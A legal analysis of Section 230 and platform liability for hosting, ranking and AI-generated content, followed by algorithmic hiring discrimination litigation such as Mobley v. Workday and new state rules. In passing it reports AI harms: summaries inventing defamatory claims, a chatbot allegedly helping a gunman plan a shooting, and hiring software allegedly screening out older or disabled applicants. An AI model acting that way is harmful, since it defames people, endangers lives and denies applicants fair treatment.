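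Suppose a customer falsely writes on a restaurant-review site that a chef served spoiled fish. The site's algorithm recommends the review to 50,000 local diners. At the top of the page, the site shows an AI summary with the claim that several customers got food poisoning, which no customer had written. The chef sues over the review, the recommendation and the summary.

| What the site did | What courts ask | Likely result for the site |
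|---|---|---|
| Hosted the review | Would the claim make the site answer for content that someone else provided? | Protected throughout the federal system |
| Recommended it | Is ranking posts part of publishing them, or is it the site's own speech or product design? | Protected in the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits, probably not in the Third |
| Wrote the summary | Did the site help create what makes the text unlawful? | Probably not protected, though appellate law is thin |

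### Hosting

A chef defamed in an online review can sue the customer who wrote it but not the site that carries it. Courts look at the duty behind a claim, whatever the plaintiff calls it. The Ninth Circuit said in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 bars a claim if the duty would require the company to monitor other people's content. The Fourth Circuit held in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a service keeps its protection even after someone tells it that a post is defamatory. Other federal appeals courts followed that reading, which Justice Thomas doubts.

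A company can owe a duty of its own despite Section 230. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her. The Ninth Circuit held that she could not sue Yahoo for leaving them online but could sue over an employee's promise to remove them.

A site also loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* recounts that Roommates.com, a flat-sharing service, required users to disclose protected characteristics in a drop-down menu. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that this made the site a developer of the discriminatory content. The court said, for example, that a site keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling in a user's message, but loses it if it deletes the "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal an artwork.

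The Second Circuit applied a similar test to EZ Lynk, which runs a kind of app store for customising cars, including some apps that disabled emission controls. The trial court had granted immunity, but the appeals court credited allegations that EZ Lynk worked with the maker of such apps while testing its system about two years before launch, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026).

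### Recommending

Most appeals courts that have faced the question treat ranking as part of publishing. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had put the group's posts in front of people likely to act on them. The Second Circuit held that publishers have always decided where to place material and whom to show it to, and that Facebook was still acting as a publisher when it used software to do this well. Chief Judge Katzmann, dissenting in part, thought that when Facebook suggests a friend or a group, it sends a message of its own.

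In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit sided with the *Force* majority. A white supremacist murdered the plaintiff's father, a pastor, at a Charleston church in 2015, and she alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit majority compared the ranking of posts to a newspaper editor's choice of front-page stories.

The Third Circuit disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after trying a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had shown her. A few weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that the First Amendment protects platforms when they compile other people's posts into a feed. The Third Circuit reasoned that if compiling a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, which protects platforms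 only against claims over other people's speech. The judges suggested that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, objects that a platform's constitutional right to arrange other people's posts does not make those posts its own words. He is right that the Third Circuit's inference doesn't follow. A newspaper has a First Amendment right to choose which letters to print, but the letters still belong to their writers. Congress wrote Section 230 to protect online services that do the same with posts. Katzmann's argument better supports the same result, because a suggestion such as "join this group" has content that no user supplied. It helps less when the harm came from a video and the platform only chose its place in the queue.

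The Ninth Circuit matters most in practice because it covers Silicon Valley. Its precedents protect recommendations under Section 230, but some of its judges want to change that. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (April 2026), Judge Berzon urged the full court to reconsider those precedents, and Judge Nelson wrote that the court had turned the statute into an all-purpose shield. Until the full court acts, plaintiffs who want to avoid those precedents can look for a way to sue in Delaware, where *Anderson* binds the federal judges.

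The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, proposes a compromise in its *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). A platform would keep immunity for recommending a post unless its algorithm materially contributed to the illegality beyond amplifying the post. An advantage of this approach is that the *Roommates* test would apply to both ranking and writing. The review site would probably be protected when it recommends the false review to diners, but could still be liable for the summary.

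### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs can avoid the dispute over recommendations by suing the company as the maker of a defective product. The Ninth Circuit allowed this approach in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and the parents of two young men who died in a car crash at very high speed said it encouraged reckless driving. The court let them sue because Snap had a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product and could have met that duty without changing or removing users' posts.

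Endless scrolling is a harder case because people scroll to see the content in the feed. Nevada's highest court allowed claims over such features in a 2025 case against TikTok and again in April 2026 against Meta. It treats content-neutral features such as autoplay as outside Section 230, and it held that they are not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. Meta objects that the court treated the same choices as Meta's own under the statute but as not expressive under the Constitution, and that "both cannot be right". But a feature can be a company's own without being expressive. Snap's speed filter was not a user's post, and it would be odd to call it an editorial opinion. Whether both of the court's conclusions are right for autoplay depends on whether it is more like that filter or an editor's layout.

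Massachusetts's highest court also rejected Meta's Section 230 defence on 10 April 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta from Claims*. Vermont's Supreme Court let the state's suit against Meta continue in 2025, but that ruling was about whether Vermont courts have jurisdiction over the company.

In August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, refused to block a state law that stops platforms from giving minors addictive feeds without parental consent. He reasoned that a feed built on a user's own activity mirrors that user's interests, so the platforms could not claim it as their speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) points out that this reasoning ought to strengthen the platforms' Section 230 defence, since a feed that only reflects users is not the platform's content. The result would be the opposite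 of that in the Third Circuit, where a platform gets First Amendment protection for its feed but loses Section 230 protection. The case is on appeal.

New York's highest court had a chance to decide the matter in *Patterson v. Meta*. The case arose from the 2022 shooting at a Buffalo supermarket, where a gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online killed ten Black people. Survivors and families argued that addictive platforms had fed him extremist material. The trial judge let their claims proceed, but the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate court, reversed in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), holding that Section 230 barred the claims.

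On 23 November 2026 the top court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three, but mostly for another reason. It held that the shooting was not a natural and foreseeable consequence of how Meta, Google and Reddit had designed their services (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). The claims against Discord, Amazon and 4chan failed because the complaints did not identify which of their features were addictive.

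In a footnote, the majority limited its ruling to cases where the features harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs. Goldman (2026) concludes in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that every legal argument remains open in an ordinary addiction suit. The votes favour the plaintiffs in such a suit. Judge Halligan joined the majority because of the missing causal link, but she agreed with the three dissenters that the complaints adequately alleged addictive design. She also doubted that New York's existing Section 230 test, which protects "traditional editorial functions", is of much use for modern platforms. The decision slightly weakens Meta's petition to the Supreme Court, since Meta had cited the intermediate court's First Amendment ruling as conflicting with Nevada's.

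### *California v. Meta*

More than 3,000 federal suits accuse Meta, TikTok, Google and Snap of designing products that addict young people. All of them are before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. She held that Section 230 barred some claims, and she let others continue. Meta asked her permission to appeal one of these rulings early, and she refused. When she ruled on claims by states, school districts and local governments, Meta appealed without asking permission.

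In federal court, a party normally cannot appeal a ruling until the final judgment. Courts make an exception for a ruling that conclusively decides an important question, separate from the merits, that an appeals court could not effectively review later. A ruling that denies an official immunity from suit qualifies, because an appeal after trial would come too late to spare the official the trial, but a ruling that rejects only a defence to liability does not, because an appeals court can still overturn the judgment.

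On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and dismissed the appeal. Meta had argued that the statute also prevents the suit itself, because it says "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law, and the first half would be redundant if it only prevented liability. Judge Nguyen answered that the sentence only makes federal law override state law. She wrote that Congress might have repeated itself for safety, or used "cause of action" to cover suits that seek an injunction instead of money. She contrasted Section 230 with an antitrust exemption in which Congress expressly granted a right to avoid the cost of discovery and trial.

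The court had sometimes called Section 230 "immunity from suit" in earlier cases. Nguyen wrote that this loose wording did not bind the panel, because none of those cases had decided when a platform could appeal. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have ruled directly on the question, had reached the same conclusion in 2016. The panel added that the trial judge's ruling was not conclusive, since she was willing to revisit the defence. It also said that deciding the defence meant examining the substance of the claims.

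Critics think the panel removed the protection that makes Section 230 useful. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) notes that the full Ninth Circuit said in *Roommates* that Section 230 must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". She expects services to remove lawful posts, or stop hosting users altogether, to avoid years of litigation. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) quotes the same opinion's warning about "death by ten thousand duck-bites".

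The passage in *Roommates* is awkward for the panel, but it concerned how judges should decide close cases, not when a platform may appeal. Trial judges can still dismiss a suit at the start, and usually will if the site merely hosts a review. Platforms also never had a settled right to an immediate appeal in the Ninth Circuit, so the ruling confirmed an existing risk. The critics' objection about expense is stronger.

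### What the wait costs

Suppose a platform has an even chance of persuading an appeals court that Section 230 bars a suit. An appeal costs $200,000, and discovery and trial cost $3 million. If the defence fails, the platform expects to pay $1 million in damages.

If the platform can appeal immediately, it spends $200,000 and has a 50% chance of ending the case. If the appeal fails, it pays a further $4 million for the trial and damages, so its expected cost is $2.2 million. If it must wait to appeal, it pays $3 million for discovery and trial, then $200,000 for the appeal, and still has a 50% chance of owing $1 million in damages, so its expected cost is $3.7 million.

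A platform that cares only about money would therefore pay up to $1.5 million more to settle, although its chance of winning on the law is the same. Even a platform certain to win in the end would spend $3.2 million, when $200,000 used to be enough.

The effect of barring early appeals varies with the defendant. Meta can spread much of its discovery across thousands of similar suits. A small forum with one suit can't, and it may give up fighting a claim that an appeals court would have thrown out. But early appeals burden plaintiffs. Meta's appeal did not fail until August 2026, and a company that expects to lose has reason to file one just for the delay. EPIC, a privacy group that had backed the plaintiffs, welcomes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

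The ruling also affects who makes the law on Section 230. A plaintiff whose whole case is dismissed can appeal immediately, because the dismissal ends the case. A platform that loses a motion to dismiss must litigate to judgment before it can appeal, and many will settle first. Appeals courts will therefore see fewer rulings against platforms, and more of those rulings will stand without review. State appeals courts can take up the question sooner. In *Patterson*, New York's appeals courts heard the platforms' appeal from a refusal to dismiss, and Nevada's highest court considered Meta's defence before trial.

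### The Los Angeles verdict

Jury awards also affect how much a platform will pay to settle. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing platforms that harm young people. It awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, according to KSL's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*. Hers was the first of about 3,300 similar cases in California's state courts to go to trial. Those cases are separate from the federal suits in Oakland.

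If all 3,300 plaintiffs won the same $6 million, the companies would owe $19.8 billion. That won't happen, but if even one in twenty won, they would owe about $1 billion. A verdict sets no precedent, and juries don't explain their reasoning, so the next jury may see the same evidence differently.

Meta asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to what other people posted and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. This is Meta's best argument against any design claim. A California appeals court is the natural place to test it, since both companies said they would appeal. That court does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit and has its own precedent in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), which the law firm Quinn Emanuel cites among decisions that let claims over product design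 or platform conduct proceed.

Meta's losses in New Mexico were much larger. A jury ordered it to pay $375 million in March for misleading consumers about safety, and in August a judge added $567 million for a teen mental health fund after finding that the company had created a public nuisance. The judge also ordered youth-safety measures. He held that Section 230 does not protect Meta's product design, algorithms or engagement features.

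### Generating

No US court appears to have granted Section 230 immunity for text that a company's own chatbot wrote. The Daily Journal article observed that courts had extended the statute to terrorist recruitment material and false dating profiles, but always where someone else had written the content. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reported that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply the statute to generative AI, at least when deciding whether to dismiss a case. The law firm represents defendants in *California v. Meta*, so it has little reason to exaggerate this reluctance.

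The most direct ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, which the federal court in San Francisco decided on 24 March 2026. The plaintiffs said that advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had drawn them into a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a share and then sell it. Meta's AI tools had allegedly generated images and text for the advertisements. The judge found that Section 230 did not cover that "degree of participation", as quoted in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). He relied on *Forrest v. Meta*, an earlier ruling in the same district that let a claim proceed because Meta's software allegedly optimised the look of scam advertisements.

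*Bouck* has limited weight even as persuasive authority. According to Atkins (2026), in *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says*, the judge found only a factual dispute over whether Meta's tools had materially contributed to the advertisements, and the plaintiffs lost on other grounds. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, nevertheless warn that platforms may lose their protection for advertising their tools produce if other courts agree.

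Most chatbot output is easier to classify than the advertisements in *Bouck*, where the advertiser supplied the sales pitch. A developer has its best argument when the software accurately repeats somebody else's false statement. If the review site's AI summary had said that one customer complained of spoiled fish, the falsehood would be the customer's, and the summary would resemble the edited message in *Roommates* that keeps its protection. Changing one complaint into several cases of food poisoning is closer to deleting the "not" from a user's message, which *Roommates* treats as an edit that loses protection.

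A Munich court made a similar distinction under German law. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had confused two publishers with other companies and falsely linked them to scams. The court issued a temporary injunction and treated the summaries as Google's own content because they made connections that none of the linked pages contained, according to Techdirt's *liability* page.

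The lack of a U.S. ruling on Section 230 immunity for AI products is limited evidence of how courts would decide the question, because companies have often not raised it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with a Character.AI chatbot for months, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment and did not raise Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She let the mother pursue product-liability claims over defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. She also refused to release Google, which the mother accused of helping to build the technology, from the case.

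The order addresses only the early stage of a case that later settled, so no appeals court reviewed it. It still gave other plaintiffs a way to describe a chatbot as a defective product, the approach that worked in *Lemmon*. That approach is simpler to use against a chatbot than against a feed because the company cannot attribute the replies to its users.

Character.AI may have had a tactical reason for not invoking Section 230. It would be awkward for a company to argue in court that its chatbot's words are protected expression and also that someone else supplied them. Platforms face the same tension over their feeds, but they can point to the user who made the video.

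OpenAI has also mostly relied on defences other than Section 230. In May 2025 it defeated a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge found that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it, that OpenAI had warned users about errors, and that Walters had proved no damages. These findings did not depend on Section 230. OpenAI listed the statute among its defences to a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, but it also argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

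In a federal suit in Florida, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company also invokes free speech, and the widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

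OpenAI can cite *Patterson* on causation, since a gunman's decision again came between the product and the victims. But the Florida judge does not have to follow a New York court, and the facts differ. The Buffalo families blamed platforms for what the gunman had read and how long he stayed online. The widow alleges that the product answered the gunman in her case and helped with the plan, so she has a shorter causal chain to prove.

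## Lower-court rulings and state laws on algorithmic discrimination

An applicant rejected by software usually sees only the rejection, so a disparate-impact case starts with figures for everyone who applied. Suppose a company uses a program to score applications for call-centre jobs and interviews only people who score above a cut-off. It interviews 200 of the 400 men who apply (50%) and 90 of the 250 women (36%).

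Dividing 36 by 50 gives 0.72. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants, so courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. If men and women had equal prospects, rates in groups of this size would typically differ by about four percentage points, which is called the standard error. The actual gap is 14 points, or 3.5 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. Courts generally look for more than two or three standard errors.

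The two tests can disagree. With a tenth as many applicants, if 20 of 40 men and 9 of 25 women are selected, the ratio is still 0.72, but chance would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the rates are 50% and 48%, the ratio is 0.96, well above 0.8, yet the gap is 2.8 standard errors. A vendor whose program handles millions of applications can therefore fail the statistical test over a difference that passes the four-fifths rule.

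Suppose the program deducts points for career gaps, which are more common among the women. The employer must now show that its scores are job-related, for example with records showing that higher scorers resolve more calls. If it succeeds, the women can propose the same program without the deduction. That version selects 195 men and 110 women from the same applicants, a selection-rate ratio of 0.90, and predicts performance equally well. If the employer refuses to switch, the women win. The employer cannot defend itself by showing that it later hired many of the women the program selected, because the Supreme Court rejected that "bottom line" defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982).

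Software makes the last step easier in principle, because a developer can build and compare many versions of a model with little effort. The applicants need access to the model or its data to do the same.

### Whether the vendor can be sued

The leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, has not reached any of those steps. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

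The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the plaintiff's first complaint but let him rewrite it. In the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that a company that takes over a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting candidates, is an agent whether it uses people or software.

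She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that no one could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. If the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable.

Lin also limited when a software maker counts as an employer's agent. If an employer sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly do, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

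Mobley lost two other arguments. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency because it does not find workers for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

The disparate-impact claims survived on thin evidence. Lin compared Mobley's record to that of 100 similar, qualified applicants who were all rejected by one employer. The comparison favors Mobley, because his 100 applications share a work history as well as a race and an age, and recruiters may have disliked something in that history. But on a motion to dismiss, a judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing calls such a motion a legal "So what?", because the defendant argues that it should win even if everything in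 the complaint is true.

### The 1.1 billion rejections

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, in which people with similar claims join one suit by opting in. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". That means Workday's AI scored or sorted them, did not recommend them, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically. The standard at this stage is low, and the only direct effect of meeting it is a notice inviting possible members to join.

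Workday objected that the group could run to hundreds of millions of people, since employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. The 1.1 billion figure is a poor measure of the case, though *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) and others have repeated it as one. Workday offered it to show that the case was unmanageable. It counts applications, not people, so someone who applied for 100 jobs could appear 100 times. It also includes applications from people under forty and from those whom a recruiter rejected without AI.

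A large number of rejections does not suggest bias either. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 13 applications for each offer, so there would have been hundreds of millions of rejections even if the software were perfectly fair. The relevant measure is the rate at which the software recommends older applicants compared with younger ones, which no court has determined.

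More than 15,000 people have joined the group. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break it up, arguing that for most members there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). Workday says the members report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The similarity proves little, because most applications fail everywhere. Workday also points out that the evidence contains no data on applicants' ages, which is more damaging because nobody can compare selection rates by age without it.

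Lin will hear that motion on 9 March 2027, together with the plaintiffs' request to represent classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Granting the request would decide only which applicants may sue together.

### Evidence the applicants cannot get

Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs' request for the results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege.

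The magistrate also held that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data, even though it hosts the data and its contracts let it release the data under a court order. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. She did order Workday to hand over workforce reports it had prepared for the government, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. Those reports may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they cannot replace the records of the employers who rejected the plaintiffs.

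Maatman and his co-authors, who advise employers, recommend running bias tests through lawyers to keep the results confidential. This protects a company that looks for problems, but it keeps the best evidence from the applicants, who must prove the disparity.

### Age claims and California law

In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held the opposite, and the Supreme Court declined to review either decision. Those circuits' rulings do not bind a judge in California, and the Ninth Circuit has not decided the question. HR Dive (2026) reports that Workday cited *Loper Bright* to challenge an earlier ruling from the same district court that favored applicants. Lin answered that the earlier judge had not relied on deference to an agency, and that the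 Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) longstanding view was persuasive under *Skidmore* anyway.

The weakest point in the nationwide age claim is that a 55-year-old in Chicago can join the collective in San Francisco over a claim that would fail in her local federal court. In July Lin refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit early because an appeal would not bring the case closer to an end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The age statute also gives employers an easier defence than Title VII does. They need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory alternative existed.

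On 22 June 2026, Lin also let the plaintiffs' claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act proceed, including for people who live outside California, because Workday allegedly builds and runs the tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Workday had argued that the act should not cover those applicants. At a hearing a week earlier, Lin called that position "odd" and said it would expose the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

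The legal basis for vendor liability is also clearer under California law than under federal law, where no federal appeals court has settled whether a software vendor is an agent. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), which concerned a company that ran medical checks on job applicants, the California Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under the act. Lin relied on *Raines* to reject Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Applicants still have to prove that Workday's tools did the employers' screening.

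Lin also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, pursue a claim of disability discrimination by proxy. The plaintiff says the software can infer poor health from medical leave or patterns that look like treatment and recovery, and then screen people out. Three months earlier, Lin had dismissed this claim because it included no factual allegations, and Bussing had doubted that screening tools could reveal such conditions. The amended claim explains how they might, but the plaintiff has not yet shown that Workday's tools do so, and the company denies that they identify protected traits. Lin dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

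### How the EEOC's argument outlived its change of policy

The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley on 9 April 2024, arguing that the developer of a screening tool can be an employment agency or an agent, according to Workforce Bulletin, a law-firm blog. Three months later, Lin rejected the employment-agency argument but accepted the agent argument. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC then removed the AI guidance its brief had cited. President Trump also told agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact.

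None of this affected the ruling. Lin's order does not mention the EEOC's brief and relies instead on the words "any agent" and on decisions of other appeals courts since the 1980s, including one that held a pension administrator liable for using mortality tables that favoured men. The EEOC can delete a web page on its own, but only Lin or a higher court can undo her order. If the agency now filed a brief supporting Workday, Lin could disagree with it.

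The agent theory is still only persuasive authority outside this case. If Workday settled before an appeal, other vendors could keep arguing that the order was wrong.

### The credit-reporting route

Two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, in California in January 2026, but they did not allege discrimination. They say that, without their knowledge or consent, the company gathered personal information from unverified third-party sources and used it to rank candidates by their "likelihood of success". Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data from candidates and its customers.

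Their suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 statute that covers reports used for hiring as well as lending. A company that compiles such reports must let people see and dispute what it holds on them. An employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The plaintiffs do not have to show that any group did worse than another. For a wilful violation, each person can claim $100 to $1,000, so a class of a million applicants could seek at least $100 million.

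The hard question is whether a ranking counts as a "consumer report". Eightfold can say it only provides software that helps employers read applications they already have. That argument is weaker if Eightfold added information that neither the applicant nor the employer supplied. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a view close to the plaintiffs' in a 2024 circular, which it withdrew along with other documents in May 2025. If the plaintiffs win, applicants would get to see their scores, which the *Mobley* plaintiffs have struggled to do.

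### State and city rules

States and cities have also written rules specifically about automated decisions.

| Rule | Start date | Main requirement | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force January 2023, enforced from 5 July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit, published results, notice to candidates | The city's consumer and worker protection department |
| California, Civil Rights Council regulations | 1 October 2025 | Existing discrimination law covers automated tools and agents; four years of records | The state's Civil Rights Department and private plaintiffs |
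| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | 1 January 2026 | No AI with a discriminatory effect in employment, no postcodes as proxies, notice of AI use | The state's human-rights agencies and private plaintiffs |
| Colorado, AI Act of 2024 | Never took effect | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | The attorney general only |

New York City's law is the oldest and shows how little a binding rule can achieve without enforcement. Auditors calculate the same ratio as in the call-centre example, but the law sets no pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.72 must publish it and may keep using the tool, though applicants can cite the figure in a discrimination suit. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation. With the first day's penalty capped at $500, a year of unaudited use could cost an employer up to $546,500.

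In practice, almost nobody pays a penalty. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, and that most test calls about them to its helpline never reached the right department. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Few applicants know that software scored them, so a system that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

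An audit can also miss bias. Sellers cites Stanford research that found a tool can pass in the aggregate while systematically screening out some groups. Suppose a tool approves 540 of 900 Black applicants and 540 of 900 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for office jobs. The ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.95 overall (56% to 59%) but 0.4 for office jobs.

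Under California's regulations, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim or a defence. An employer that wants credit for its tests would probably have to disclose them, and so lose the secrecy that protected Workday.

Illinois law addresses unequal effects directly, so an employer there gains little from the federal government's retreat. Connecticut goes further on one point, barring employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim from 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Under that rule, the call-centre company could not excuse its results by saying that the program had made the choice.

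Colorado's act would have been the broadest, covering AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and education. It required developers to warn customers about known risks of discrimination. Companies using the systems were required to assess their impact every year, tell people about the AI, and offer an appeal against adverse decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 while urging legislators to revise it. They postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review.

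Companies that prepared for the original act spent money on a duty that never took effect, so those that waited did better and may wait longer before preparing for the next law.

### Should the vendor pay?

According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that it only supplies software and that its customers made all the disputed hiring decisions. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides which features to switch on and whom to reject. On this view, a court would have to examine every job separately to decide whether Workday had acted as anyone's agent.

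Lin answered in 2025 that a biased recommendation can disadvantage older applicants even if a person makes the final choice, and that the same system made the recommendations everywhere. That reasoning is sound if recruiters use the scores, but it fails for an employer whose recruiters read every application and ignored the scores. The plaintiffs will need evidence of what recruiters did with low scores, and Workday's customers hold most of it.

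A second objection is that holding vendors liable will make them withdraw useful tools or charge more for them, when employers are already responsible for their own hiring. But employers usually cannot inspect a vendor's model, and small employers have little power to demand changes. The vendor can fix a fault once for all its customers. Under the reasoning in Lin's spreadsheet example, companies that sell general-purpose software are also protected, and the risk falls on those that sell judgments about people.

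### Should unequal results be enough?

Opponents of disparate impact say that unequal results often reflect differences in education or experience that the employer did not cause. A tool that measures a necessary skill accurately will reproduce those differences. Under the doctrine, an employer that proves the skill matters wins unless there is a better alternative. But proving this can be expensive, and a small employer may drop a good test it cannot afford to defend.

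The constitutional objection, which is harder to answer, is that an employer worried about its ratios may start choosing people by race or sex. The Justice Department stressed this danger in its June 2026 opinion. Removing the career-gap deduction avoids the problem because the new rule treats every applicant alike. Adjusting women's scores separately until the ratio reached 0.8 would not avoid it, and Title VII expressly forbids doing so. In an intermediate case, a developer might train 50 models and choose the one with the smallest racial gap. Every applicant would face the same model, but the developer would have considered race in choosing it. Courts have not settled whether this is sensible testing or a racial preference.

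### What *Inclusive Communities* left open

The Supreme Court did not reach that question in its 2015 housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. A Dallas group claimed that Texas had kept the city segregated by approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs.

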